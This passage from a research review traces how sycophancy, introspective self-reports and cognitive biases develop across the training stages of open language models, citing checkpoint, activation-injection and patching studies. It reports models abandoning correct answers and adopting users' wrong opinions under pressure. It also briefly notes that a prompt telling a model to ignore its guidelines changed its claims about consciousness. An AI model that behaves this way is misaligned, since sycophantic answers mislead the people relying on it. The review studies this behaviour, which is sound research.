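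Each multiple-choice question appeared in 81 versions. One was the question alone, and the other 80 each added a sentence naming an option. There were 40 kinds of sentence, each used once with the right option and once with a wrong one. They included "One of the listed options is B", the user's own opinion, a professor's statement and a claim by a stranger who is nearly always wrong. Like De Marez and colleagues, Yao and colleagues measured the effect of each sentence in log-odds and also recorded whether the answer changed.

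Every base model already followed claims to some degree, and the relative effects of different claims were much the same as in its chat-tuned descendants. The team chose ten comparisons, such as a professor against an unreliable stranger, and checked them in every lineage and on all four question sets. The direction of the difference was the same in the base model and the released model in 196 of 200 cases. But much of the effect in base models was priming. Mentioning an option without endorsing it had at least half the effect of a professor's statement, and sometimes all of it. The user's opinion or a professor's statement added only about 1 in log-odds beyond the effect of a mention.

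Post-training raised that extra push to between 2 and 4 in OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, but left it roughly unchanged in the Llama 3.1 lineage, which includes Tulu 3. The tuned models still changed their answers less often than the base models did, because post-training had multiplied their leads by 2 to 20.

The result was different in conversations, where the user replied to the model's answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." This objection names no option, so Yao and colleagues could not measure a push towards one and instead measured how often models gave up correct answers. They divided the questions into fifths according to how firmly each model held its answer. The base models they could test gave up at most 20 per cent of their correct answers in nearly every fifth, and almost none in the firmest. The released models gave up more than half of their loosely held answers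 and between 6 and 52 per cent of the firmest. Yao and colleagues could not test OLMo 2's base model because it stopped answering with a letter.

Sycophancy was present after SFT in both lineages with intermediate checkpoints, but the later stages had opposite effects. Tulu 3 gave up most answers after SFT and fewer after DPO, while OLMo 2's rate rose after SFT, again after DPO and again after reinforcement learning. When the user named another answer in the second message, the tuned models switched to it in 61 to 100 per cent of cases, compared with 12 to 52 per cent when the same sentence came with the question. OLMo 2 gave up all of its firmest answers. Qwen2.5's chat version gave up about a quarter of its firmest answers, fewer than its base model did, so chat tuning does not necessarily produce this weakness.

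### A sudden rise during mid-training

None of the 13 checkpoints came from the middle of pretraining or from mid-training. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) covers those stages with 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages, 504 of them from pretraining. Early checkpoints may not have stable answers, so Huang and Cai wrote the assistant's first answer themselves. They used 240 short moral stories, including one in which someone puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. Each story is followed by a question about whether the act was wrong or acceptable, and is tested once with each answer. The user then states an opinion, challenges the answer without naming another, or makes a neutral remark about having looked at the question again.

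Their main measure is the extra flip rate, where a flip is a switch away from the supplied answer:

$$\text{extra flip rate} = P(\text{flip} \mid \text{opposing opinion}) - P(\text{flip} \mid \text{neutral remark})$$

The measure uses the probabilities of the two possible answers, so it captures small shifts, but it is not on the log-odds scale. Subtracting the second term matters a great deal because, at the end of Olmo 3's general pretraining, the 7-billion-parameter model abandoned the supplied answer 46 per cent of the time after a neutral remark.

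Over the first 2,000 steps of mid-training, about 4 per cent of that stage, Olmo 3's extra flip rate rose from 24 to 59 percentage points. The published figures imply that the share of answers it changed after an opposing opinion rose from about 70 to 91 per cent, while the share it changed after a neutral remark fell from 46 to about 32 per cent. Its tendency to follow an opinion given in a single message, where it had no earlier answer to change, stayed the same. Part of the rise may therefore come from a better understanding of how turns in a dialogue relate to each other.

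Huang and Cai connect the rise to the instruction data in Olmo 3's mid-training mix. Other lineages complicate that explanation. Apertus, a Swiss model with 8 billion parameters, had instruction-style text in its pretraining data, but its extra flip rate was only 10 points in the base model and rose to 27 after SFT. K2-Horizon, with 3.7 billion parameters, already yielded at its first available checkpoint and showed no trend over the next 52. Huang and Cai acknowledge that they can locate a change but not isolate its cause.

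In most lineages, the base models already yielded, and post-training then moved the extra flip rate up or down by a median of 11 points. Olmo 3's two main post-training routes start from the same base model, but the rate fell in Instruct and rose in Think, which writes out its reasoning. The direction can also depend on the questions. On a second set of 240 factual claims, Instruct's extra flip rate was 50 points, compared with 39 for the base model.

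### The questions on which a model yields

Two models with similar averages can give in to the user on different questions. Hermes-3 and Meta's chat model both come from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model. On the peanut story, the user's opposing opinion raised Hermes-3's flip probability from 12 to 94 per cent, but Meta's only from 49 to 60.

Huang and Cai tested how early in training this pattern forms. For each checkpoint, they recorded how much pressure moved the answer to each story, this time in log-odds, and used the results to predict the same quantities in the final model. The checkpoint's answers without pressure served as a baseline, so the score is the share of the remaining error that the pressure results removed:

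$$I = 1 - \frac{\text{error with baseline and pressure results}}{\text{error with baseline alone}}$$

If the baseline leaves a squared error of 100 and adding the pressure results cuts it to 15, $I$ is 0.85. $I$ was also 0.85 when the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 was predicted from its own DPO checkpoint. It was 0.44 when the prediction came from the SFT checkpoint, 0.19 from a model Meta trained from the same base model, and 0.03 from the base model itself.

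The pattern was similar elsewhere. Base models had a median of 0.03 across 29 lineages, and on the Olmo 3 and Tulu 3 routes most of the final pattern was in place after DPO. The claim that preference tuning has little effect on sycophancy is therefore, at best, true only of averages. In Tulu 3, DPO changed which questions the model gave in on, even where its average score in other tests changed little.

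This can help people check a model before release. Huang and Cai tried to pick out the 20 per cent of stories on which the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 was most sensitive to pressure. They identified 90 per cent of those stories using the DPO checkpoint and 50 per cent using the sibling model, compared with the 20 per cent expected from random choice.

Among the final OLMo 2 models, which range from 1 to 32 billion parameters, larger models relied more on the verdict they would have given without pressure, but the base models showed no such trend. De Marez and colleagues also found that resistance to pressure grew with size mainly among tuned models.

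### Where the results agree and conflict

The table gives the averages by stage. Every row shows a rate or probability of choices, except the two marked as log-odds. "Before SFT" includes mid-training where a developer used it, and a dash means there is no figure.

| Study and measure | Model | Before SFT | After SFT | After preference tuning | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues: correct answers abandoned after rebuttals | SmolLM3 | 65.9%, then 24.5% after mid-training | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
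| | Olmo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tulu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Yang and colleagues: agreement with the user's opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4%, then higher after mid-training | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | Olmo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| | Tulu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Yang and colleagues: sycophantic advice | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
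| | Olmo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tulu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |
| Yao and colleagues: correct answers abandoned after a bare objection | OLMo 2 7B | not measurable | present | higher | higher again |
| | Tulu 3 8B | at most 20% in each fifth | highest | below SFT | below SFT |
| Yao and colleagues: push from a professor's claim beyond a mere mention (log-odds) | OLMo 2 7B | about 1 | – | – | 2 to 4 |
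| The same (log-odds) | Tulu 3 8B | about 1 | about 0 | – | about 1 |
| Huang and Cai: extra flip rate under an opposing opinion, moral stories | Olmo 3 7B | 24 points, then 59 early in mid-training and 54 in the base model | – | – | lower (Instruct) or higher (Think), by about 15 points at most |
| | Apertus 8B | 10 points | 27 points | – | 30 points |

All three studies found some sycophancy before post-training, so not all of it comes from tuning. Their results differ on whether base models abandon their answers in conversation. The Llama 3.1 base model with 8 billion parameters, which all three tested, gave up at most a fifth of its correct answers in each group after the bare objection, about half when the user named another answer, and 59 per cent after the escalating rebuttals. In Huang and Cai's factual test, an opposing opinion raised its flip rate by 6 points, or 13 with a chat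 template.

The wording of the objection explains part of this. A rebuttal that names an answer and cites a source gives the model far more to follow than "Are you sure?", which alone affected Olmo 3 barely more than a neutral remark did. Another part is probably that Yang and colleagues counted every change from right to wrong, including changes that any second message might have caused. The number of options may also matter. Yao and colleagues' base models kept their answers less often on a set of questions with only two options, where telling a model it is wrong points to the other answer. Their result may not hold for smaller models, since they cite work by Genadi and colleagues in which base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters gave up about half their answers under a bare challenge.

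These differences affect the conclusion about SFT. Between the Llama 3.1 base model and Tulu 3's SFT checkpoint, yielding to objections rose in one study and fell in another. Testing each kind of objection on the same questions, always against a neutral remark, would show how much of the conflict comes from the tests.

The results for the stages after SFT agree more closely. Yang and colleagues and Yao and colleagues both found that Tulu 3 abandoned fewer answers after DPO. Both teams also found that OLMo models abandoned more, though one tested Olmo 3 and the other OLMo 2. Their agreement across such different prompts suggests that whether preference tuning increases or reduces sycophancy depends on the developer's data and settings.

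### Other behaviours by stage

Not every behaviour develops the way sycophancy does. Huang and Cai also recorded the moral verdicts that each checkpoint gave without a supplied answer or any pressure. A choice between "wrong" and "acceptable" is a narrow measure of a model's expressed values, but it let them follow those values through training. The verdicts could change sharply during pretraining, even where they stayed close to the base model's afterwards. The pattern of yielding on the same stories formed much later.

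Karouzos and colleagues found that the variety of Olmo 3's replies, by contrast, fell most during SFT. The stage that most affects one behaviour can therefore have little effect on another, even in the same model.

### What the order of stages hides

The evidence comes from few independent training recipes. Olmo 3 and Tulu 3 come from the same institute and share some training data, and most developers release no intermediate checkpoints. Each checkpoint also comes from a single training run, so nobody knows how much the results would vary across repeated runs.

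Each new stage changes both the data and the training method, so a rise in sycophancy at SFT could come from imitation itself or from the particular replies the model imitates. Yang and colleagues point out that many of those replies come from larger commercial models that had already gone through preference tuning. Human preferences could therefore have shaped the SFT data indirectly.

The fixed order of the stages also makes the effect of preference tuning hard to judge. SmolLM3 already agreed with users' opinions 91.8 per cent of the time when preference tuning began, which left little room for an increase. The same preference data might have had a large effect if applied directly to the base model.

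The Allen Institute trained five versions of Olmo 3 with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, skipping SFT and DPO. Huang and Cai found that the base model's responses to pressure predicted the final pattern much better in these versions ($I$ between 0.33 and 0.94) than in Instruct and Think ($I$ less than 0.1). The base model's pattern can thus survive further training. But these versions were also trained on different tasks, so the comparison does not show which of these differences preserved the pattern.

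## Internal mechanisms before and after tuning

Tests at each stage of training can show when a model starts to yield to users, but not whether tuning built something new inside the network or strengthened something already there. A behaviour can look new even though its mechanism existed before tuning, for instance if tuning only removed something that had suppressed it. Tuning may also change the mechanism without changing the behaviour, so that the base model and its tuned version reach the same answer through different internal computations. Researchers investigate these possibilities by reading and altering a network's internal activity.

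### Activations, heads and directions

A network represents each token as a long list of numbers, called *activations*, which every layer updates. The activations after the last layer determine the probabilities for the next token. Within a layer, *attention heads* bring in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each token's activations separately.

Many concepts correspond to a *direction* in the activations, meaning a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across the list. To find one for bread, researchers record the activations when a model reads "Tell me about bread" and subtract the average for similar requests about other words. They can then add the pattern while the model reads something else:

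$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations at one layer, $v$ is the direction and $\alpha$ is the strength of the injection. The prompt and the parameters stay the same, so any change in the output must come from the injection. Researchers can also delete a direction by subtracting the part of the activations that lies along it.

### Asking a model about an injected concept

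In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) tested whether Anthropic's Claude models' reports about their internal states depend on those states. Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations, then asked whether it detected one. In one trial, Lindsey injected a direction taken from text in capital letters. Claude Opus 4.1 replied that it noticed what seemed to be an injected thought, and connected it with loudness or shouting. Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and correctly named injected concepts about 20 per cent of the time at the best layer and injection strength.

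Naming the injected concept is less impressive than detecting the injection. Injecting the concept of bread makes the word "bread" more likely, so a model asked what it is thinking about may say "bread" without any further process. Saying "yes" when asked whether a concept was injected requires something more, because "yes" has no special connection with bread. The model also answered before writing anything about the concept, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own words.

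Lindsey counts a model's report about its internal state as introspective only if it is accurate, depends causally on that state, and does not rely on the model reading its own output. The report must also come from an internal representation of being in that state, such as having a thought about bread, and not just from a tendency to say "bread". The experiments give only indirect evidence that this last condition is met. Other details in the model's replies, such as a remark that the thought stands out unnaturally, may be made up.

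Some older Claude models tended to refuse these exercises. Variants that Anthropic trained from the same base models to avoid refusals did better. Post-training can therefore change the result even when pretraining is identical.

### The stage at which detection appears

Anthropic has not released its base models, so the best evidence about training stages comes from open models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) repeats the experiment with 500 concepts, mainly on the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3. A second language model judged whether each reply reported an injection. The researchers compared how often replies did so after an injection (the detection rate) with how often they did so without one (the false-alarm rate).

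The chat-tuned Gemma detected 38 per cent of injections and gave no false alarms. Its base model answered yes 39.5 to 41.7 per cent of the time after injections of moderate strength and 42.3 per cent of the time without any, so its answers did not indicate whether an injection had taken place. The prompt stated that half of the trials would include an injection, so a model that was only predicting how the conversation might continue would probably answer yes about half the time.

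The researchers tested the official checkpoints of OLMo-3.1-32B, another open model, in order. The base and SFT models both gave many false alarms, and the DPO checkpoint was the first to distinguish the two kinds of trial. To find out what in DPO made the difference, they trained the SFT checkpoint further in several ways on the same 5,000 preference pairs. They also applied DPO directly to the base model. The middle column below shows the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate.

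| Training | Detections minus false alarms (points) | Detected and correctly named |
|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | +14.4 | 7.0% |
| Another loss that contrasts the two replies, with a KL penalty | +14.3 | 6.8% |
| DPO without the reference model | +12.8 | 5.8% |
| Official DPO checkpoint | +9.8 | 3.5% |
| DPO applied directly to the base model | +8.4 | 2.4% |
| DPO with preferences shuffled at random | +0.6 | 3.6% |
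| Official SFT checkpoint | −11.5 | 1.7% |
| SFT on the preferred replies | −13.5 | 4.6% |
| SFT on the preferred replies, with a KL penalty | −15.6 | 4.8% |
| DPO with preferences reversed | −21.8 | 1.0% |

Training on the contrast between preferred and rejected replies helped, but imitating the preferred replies did not, with or without a KL penalty. The preferences had to be consistent, since shuffling them removed the effect. DPO also helped without SFT, but the gain was smaller. The last column shows why counting correct reports is not enough. SFT on the preferred replies led to more correctly named concepts than the official DPO checkpoint, but also to so many false alarms that a "yes" was uninformative.

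A negative score may arise because injections sometimes garble the reply and the judge was told to count incoherent replies as no detection. It need not mean that the model detected injections and then denied them. Suppose a model answers yes 60 per cent of the time, with or without an injection, and injections garble a fifth of its replies. It would score 48 minus 60, or −12, with no sensitivity to injections at all. A model that rarely answers yes would lose far fewer points to garbling. The 26-point gap between the SFT checkpoint and standard DPO therefore probably overstates the improvement, and the rise above zero is better evidence than the size of the gap.

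The subject of the preference data made little difference. Pairs about safety alone added 3.8 points, pairs about mathematics alone added 7.8, and multilingual pairs alone added 14.9. Training on all but one subject added at least 8.3 points, whichever was left out. The ability therefore does not require examples in which an assistant discusses its inner states. Olmo 3's preference data often pairs a large model's reply with a small model's, so the useful pairs might have general quality in common, but this is a conjecture, and the researchers did not identify the cause of the change.

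DPO does not always have this effect either. With the DPO setting $\beta$ at 0.5, which holds the model closer to its starting point, OLMo scored −0.3. On Gemma's base model, the researchers' best DPO run reached +4.6, compared with +38.2 for Google's chat-tuned version. Most of the change in Gemma must come from something else in Google's tuning process, or from much more training of the same kind.

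SFT can produce other kinds of self-report. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, define introspection as a model's ability to predict its own behaviour. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to answer 500 questions with randomly assigned words. The model then got better at predicting the first or second word of its response, although its training included no such prediction questions. This improvement may not require the model to inspect its internal states, because a model that has learned to link a question with a word could produce that word whenever the question appears.

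### Gates and evidence carriers

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also traces how the tuned Gemma arrives at its answer. The researchers used a tool called a transcoder to split each MLP's activity into *features*, patterns that each respond to a limited range of inputs. They found two groups of features that matter for detection.

*Gate* features, mostly in later layers, push the model towards "No". They are most active when there is no injection and become less active as the injection gets stronger. *Evidence carriers* are concentrated in the layers just after the injection, and their activity rises with its strength. Some respond to particular concepts, such as words about geology when the injected concept is granite. Hundreds of thousands of evidence carriers, each with a small effect, together suppress the gates. Once the gates are suppressed enough, the model no longer gives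 its default "No".

The researchers tested this account by changing one part at a time. Resetting the strongest gates to their normal level during injections cut detection from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. Copying the gates' suppressed state into trials without an injection led the model to claim it detected one up to 25.1 per cent of the time. Disabling the evidence carriers roughly doubled the activity of the most important gate. With the gates reset, the model could still often name the concept if the researchers wrote "Yes, I detect an injected thought" for it. Detection and naming therefore rely largely on different parts of the model.

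The paper's summary describes this circuit as absent in base models, but its detailed results are mixed. In Gemma's base model, the response of the most important gate was "substantially weaker", and two other gates lacked the typical response. In another test, the MLP in layer 45 mattered most in the tuned model, where replacing its output with its normal average reduced detection from 39.0 to 24.2 per cent. No single layer stood out in the base model. Some parts of the circuit may therefore have existed before tuning, but they did not work together to control the answer.

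### How much of the ability is new

Gemma's tuned model answers yes after an injection about as often as its base model. Nearly all the improvement comes from the false-alarm rate falling from 42 per cent to zero. Post-training teaches assistants to deny having thoughts and feelings, so it may only have made Gemma more likely to answer no.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate sensitivity from a readiness to say yes, gives a way to check. If $H$ is the detection rate, $F$ the false-alarm rate and $z$ the function that converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, sensitivity is

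$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

A general reluctance to say yes lowers $H$ and $F$ together and leaves $d'$ unchanged. For Gemma's base model, $d'$ is effectively zero (about −0.1). For the tuned model, it is about 2, even if the true false-alarm rate is as high as 1 per cent. Reluctance alone would also have reduced the detection rate, so tuning must have made the answer depend on the injection in a way it had not before.

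The tuned model's trained tendency to answer "No" hides some of this sensitivity. Earlier work identified a direction in the activations that controls whether a chat model refuses harmful requests. At a weaker injection strength, the tuned Gemma detected 10.8 per cent of injections. Deleting the refusal direction raised this to 63.8 per cent, while false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 per cent. Deleting a random direction did not produce a similar gain.

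It is harder to tell whether the deletion improved sensitivity or only lowered the threshold for answering yes. If the true false-alarm rate was originally 1 per cent, $d'$ rose from 1.1 to 1.8. If it was 0.1 per cent, $d'$ was already about 1.8 and did not change. Either way, the intact model often answered no even though its activations contained information that could have supported a correct yes.

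Two other experiments support the same conclusion. In the first, the researchers used DPO to fine-tune five chat models to affirm that they have something that plays the role internal states play in people. All five then detected more injections, with almost no extra false alarms, whereas training the models to sound emotional caused many false alarms. In the second, the researchers trained a single pattern and added it to Gemma's activations on every trial. It raised detection of concepts outside its training set by 75 points, without false alarms. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) warns that fine-tuning for such a task may install a special-purpose mechanism instead of revealing a general capacity. This warning is weaker for the second experiment, because a pattern that is the same on every trial cannot by itself signal whether an injection has taken place.

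The comparison with base models can also miss abilities that do not show in a model's answers. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports signs of detection in the middle layers of a chat-tuned Qwen model that mostly did not reach its answers. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, that model's detection rate rose from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent when the prompt included accurate information about how introspection might work. But such prompts can increase false alarms, which reached 97 per cent in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model given a document in favour of introspection. A base model might do better with another prompt, and measuring the log-odds of "yes" and "no" would pick up weaker effects than judging written replies.

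Injections may also push a model towards "yes" on any question. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes this objection from Victor Godet, who found that injecting concepts into a Mistral model shifted its answers towards yes about as much on questions such as whether 1 + 1 = 3 as on questions about the injection. A low false-alarm rate does not rule this out, because control trials involve no injection. To test it, the researchers took pairs of easily detected concepts and injected the difference between the two in both directions. If detection depended on a single "yes" direction, adding and subtracting the same pattern could not both produce a yes, but both did in 23.3 per cent of pairs. Godet later found detection above chance in a task without yes-or-no answers.

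*Can LLMs Introspect?* accepts that models can detect injections, but questions whether they represent their own states or only react to an irregularity and report it. The circuit in Gemma is consistent with the second explanation. Some of its evidence carriers normally respond to interjections and abrupt changes in informal text, so tuning may have connected an existing sensitivity to surprises with a question about injected thoughts.

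The ability is also narrow. Gemma detected some concepts, such as garlic, in nearly every trial and never detected 63 of the 500. It gave no false alarms in trials numbered 1 to 10, but the words "Trial 30" reliably led it to report a thought about apples that nobody had injected. It also gave invented reports when the conversation was written as a story. Removing the chat template did not have this effect, so the plain-text prompt probably does not explain the base model's failure.

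### Where self-reports come from

In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst argues that a model's statements about itself are normally poor evidence of its internal workings, because the training data is enough to explain them. The phrase "as an AI language model" never occurs in the 383 billion tokens of the Pile, and occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens in Dolma, a newer pretraining dataset. In OLMo 2's supervised fine-tuning data it occurs about 2,664 times per billion tokens, and in the preference data about 4,907 times.

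The model's output changed at the same stages. Given the opening "As an AI language model, I don't have", the OLMo 2 base model with 1 billion parameters gave "feelings" a probability of 0.1 per cent as the next word and "access" 96 per cent. After SFT, the probability of "feelings" rose to 25 per cent. When asked directly in a plain question-and-answer format, the SFT model claimed an inner life in 25 per cent of its answers, which fell to 12 per cent after DPO. In the final model, removing the chat template raised the share of such answers from 8 to 32 per cent.

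The final model also gave inconsistent answers about whether it was conscious. The answer was no in 23 of 25 replies to the plain question, but yes in 19 of 25 when the prompt included an instruction to ignore its guidelines. When asked to write a diary entry as itself, it usually described a human day, with walks by a river or birdsong in the morning.

Šekrst holds that a self-report counts as evidence only if "I" refers to the system that produces it and the reported state helps cause the report. Raters who compare replies cannot see a model's internal states, so their choices would not reveal a false denial of consciousness, and tuning would reinforce it anyway. The argument applies equally to claims of consciousness, so quoting a chatbot cannot settle whether it is conscious. It also applies to the expressions of distress discussed earlier, which may reflect the training text rather than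 any state the words describe.

Yet we can know where a model learned a sentence without knowing what causes the model to produce it on a particular occasion. People also learn from others how to talk about pain, but whether someone says "that hurts" still depends on what is happening to them. Šekrst accepts this point, and her standard allows a report whose form was learned in training if changing an independently identified internal state while keeping the prompt fixed also changes the report. She calls Lindsey's injections "a genuine example", though an unreliable one in a narrow domain.

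The results for Gemma strengthen that answer. Researchers derive the bread direction from requests to talk about bread, so they identify the state without using reports of injected thoughts. The wording of "No, I do not detect an injected thought" may come entirely from tuning, but which answer the model gives depends on the injection, through gates that researchers can switch on or off. This evidence covers one kind of report in an artificial setting, and it does not show that a model's statements about consciousness or distress depend on corresponding states. It also gives no particular reason to think that an injected concept is an experience.

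### The heads that carry a user's opinion

For sycophancy, the internal evidence mostly suggests that chat-tuned models rely on mechanisms already formed in pretraining. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, looked for the attention heads that make a model adopt a user's wrong answer. They used multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and engineering that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered correctly on its own but got wrong after the user named another option.

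Their method, called patching, runs the model on the question with and without the opinion, then copies the output of one head from the plain run into the other. If $\Delta$ is the log-odds of the correct answer against the user's answer, the effect of the head is

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{opinion}}}{\Delta_{\text{plain}} - \Delta_{\text{opinion}}}$$

Suppose the log-odds are 3 without the opinion and −1 with it, and patching one head raises them to −0.6. This reverses a tenth of the shift, so the head's effect is 0.1.

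A control condition swapped the labels of two options, which changed the correct label without adding an opinion. Heads that mattered in both conditions were therefore probably retrieving the answer, and most of them were in layer 17 or later. The heads that mattered only when the user had stated an opinion were several layers earlier. So the model processes the user's opinion before it retrieves an answer, and the opinion then biases the retrieval. Patching four of the early heads reduced sycophantic answers from 100 to 13.5 per cent on the selected questions.

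The early heads do more than copy a letter. Eight of the ten strongest were still among the ten strongest when the user described the answer without using any of its words, for example by calling hydrogen "the lightest and most abundant element".

Chen and colleagues then repeated the analysis on the Llama base model. The base and tuned models shared seven of their ten strongest early heads and nine of their ten strongest late heads.

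| | Early heads (user's opinion) | Late heads (answer retrieval) |
|---|---|---|
| Shared among the top ten | 7 | 9 |
| Correlation of effects between models | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Slope (tuned effect for each unit of base effect) | 1.33 | 1.01 |
| Average effect in the base model, tuned model's top ten | 0.051 | 0.118 or 0.117 |
| Average effect in the tuned model, same heads | 0.116 | 0.118 or 0.117 |

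Tuning left the late heads almost unchanged, but the strongest early heads had more than twice as much effect in the tuned model as in the base model. Choosing the ten strongest heads in the tuned model exaggerates this contrast somewhat, since a few will rank that high by chance. However, the correlation and slope together imply that the effects of all the early heads were about twice as spread out in the tuned model, and this estimate doesn't depend on that choice.

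Chen and colleagues conclude that tuning amplifies the parts of the model that carry an opinion. But they measured each head's share of the total shift, and if tuning concentrated the same influence in fewer heads, those heads' shares would also grow. That explanation would fit Yao and colleagues' finding that, in the Llama 3.1 lineage, post-training hardly changed how much further a professor's claim pushed models than a mere mention did.

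The team also replaced the user's opinion, which ordinary sycophancy tests include, with a bare statement such as "The answer is (B)". They did this for both models because the base model has no settled convention about who "I" and "you" are. The tuned model kept its chat template. A base model that follows such a statement may be continuing a document that has already given the answer, which is not quite the same as agreeing with a person.

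When the user only asked "Are you sure?", just four of the ten strongest early heads were the same as when the user stated an opinion. Several of the others seemed to suppress the model's original answer. This difference may help explain why the studies of training stages disagreed about base models, since some used bare objections and others named an answer. Chen and colleagues compared base and tuned models only for stated answers, so tuning could still have produced the heads behind the response to bare objections.

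### Features found only in chat-tuned models

Studies of one behaviour can miss changes elsewhere in the network. A *crosscoder* compares two models more broadly, by learning one dictionary of features for both. For any text, each feature $j$ has a single level of activity $f_j$, but it has a separate direction in each model. Leaving out constant terms, the crosscoder reconstructs the two sets of activations as

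$$h^{\text{base}} \approx \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}}, \qquad h^{\text{chat}} \approx \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}}$$

If $d_j^{\text{base}}$ has a length of zero, the feature contributes nothing to the reconstruction of the base model's activations. Earlier researchers thought these "chat-only" features were probably concepts that fine-tuning had introduced. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that they can be artifacts of the crosscoder method.

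The trouble comes from a penalty that keeps the number of active features small. The original version charges for each feature in proportion to its activity and the combined length of its two directions. Suppose a concept contributes 1 unit to the chat model's activations and 0.15 to the base model's, and the penalty is 0.4 per unit. Minimising the squared error plus the penalty reduces each contribution by 0.2, or to zero if it was smaller than that. The crosscoder would record 0.8 for the chat model and nothing for the base model, although the concept was present in both. (The numbers are invented.)

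Minder and colleagues also describe an error that can affect concepts equally strong in both models. The penalty for one shared feature with directions of length 1 in each model is the same as for a chat-only feature and a base-only feature of length 1 each. The penalty therefore doesn't favour the shared version, and the crosscoder may split a concept that existed before tuning into two features. The team found pairs of chat-only and base-only features that pointed in exactly the same direction.

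Minder and colleagues checked for both errors by measuring how well each supposedly chat-only feature could explain the base model's activations if it was rescaled. The original method had produced 3,176 chat-only features when comparing the base and chat versions of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and many of them failed this test. Minder and colleagues then trained a crosscoder with a fixed budget of active features instead of a penalty on length. Splitting a shared concept into two features now uses two places in the budget, and small contributions no longer shrink to zero. This version found fewer features that looked chat-only, but more that passed the test.

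The features that passed included ones for false information, for personal questions put to the model and for several triggers of refusal. Others responded to the markers of the chat template. Adding the chat-specific features to the base model's activations brought its predictions closer to the chat model's, so these features help to produce the difference in behaviour. Tuning therefore seems to add some representations, at least in this model. However, the comparison covers only one middle layer, and a concept missing from that layer of the base model could still appear in another layer.

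## Experiments that change only the fine-tuning

Researchers who do the fine-tuning themselves can separate the effects of data and training method, which are mixed together in developers' checkpoints. They train copies of one starting model on datasets that differ in a single respect, so any difference between the copies beyond random variation is due to that one change. The DPO experiments on introspection in the previous section used a version of this design that kept the starting checkpoint and preference pairs the same and varied the loss function.

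With two base models and two datasets, researchers can also measure the influence of pretraining. Suppose model A scores 0.5 on a test of bias after tuning on dataset 1, and model B scores −0.2 after tuning on dataset 2. The gap of 0.7 could come from the base models or from the data. If A then scores 0.4 after tuning on dataset 2 and B scores −0.1 after tuning on dataset 1, changing the base model moves the score by 0.6 and changing the data moves it by only 0.1. (The numbers are invented.)

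### Swapping the tuning data between two base models

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* calls this design *cross-tuning* and applies it to OLMo-7B and T5-11B. OLMo's usual instruction data is Tulu-2, a set of dialogues between users and an assistant. T5's is Flan, which covers more than 1,000 language tasks and gives one answer to each instruction. The team tuned each base model on each dataset with three random seeds, which gave 12 models.

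The team tested them for 32 biases. Two were the certainty effect and belief bias, and the other 30 came from a larger collection with 1,000 test cases for each bias. One of those 30 is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences an estimate. The control question is what share of a budget to allocate to some purpose, and the treatment adds an earlier question about whether the share should be more than 74 per cent.

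A few biases were close to zero with one random seed and much stronger with another. Bias scores varied slightly more between seeds than general-knowledge test scores did. Averages over three seeds were steadier but only partly matched the developers' own tuned models, with correlations of 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5.

To compare whole patterns of bias, the team treated each model's scores as a point in space and asked which way of grouping the points worked better. One measure is the silhouette score. For a single model it is

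$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

where $a$ is the average distance to the other models in its group and $b$ the average distance to the models in the other group. An average near 1 means two tight and separate groups, and an average near 0 means that the grouping explains almost nothing.

| Grouping | Silhouette, one score per bias | Silhouette, separate scores for each scenario | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups |
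|---|---|---|---|---|
| By base model | 0.104 | 0.066 | 1.183 | 1.327 |
| By tuning data | 0.028 | 0.034 | 1.235 | 1.282 |
| By an algorithm that sees only the scores | 0.104 | 0.052 | 1.203 | 1.334 |
| At random | 0.014 | 0.006 | 1.253 | 1.267 |

The distances in the last two columns are calculated from one score per bias. Models with the same base were about 11 per cent closer to each other than to the rest, while models with the same tuning data were only about 4 per cent closer. When the team used the scores for separate scenarios, grouping by tuning data still did better than chance, so the tuning data had a detectable influence.

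The paper concludes that biases come primarily from pretraining. Its figures support the weaker claim that the choice of base model mattered more than which of these two datasets was used. A silhouette score of 0.104 is low, and much of the variation between models was unrelated to either factor.

T5 and OLMo differ in size, architecture and training objective as well as in their pretraining text, so "pretraining" in this comparison includes all of these differences. The team also fine-tuned them with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the network and adjusts a small set of added parameters. This could preserve more of the base model's tendencies than full fine-tuning would. A second test partly addresses both problems. It used six models that other people had fully fine-tuned from Llama 2 and Mistral, on either Tulu-2 or shared ChatGPT conversations. The two base models are about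 the same size and have similar architectures. The six fine-tuned models again grouped by base model, although nobody had controlled how they were trained.

### Why the base model's scores were near zero

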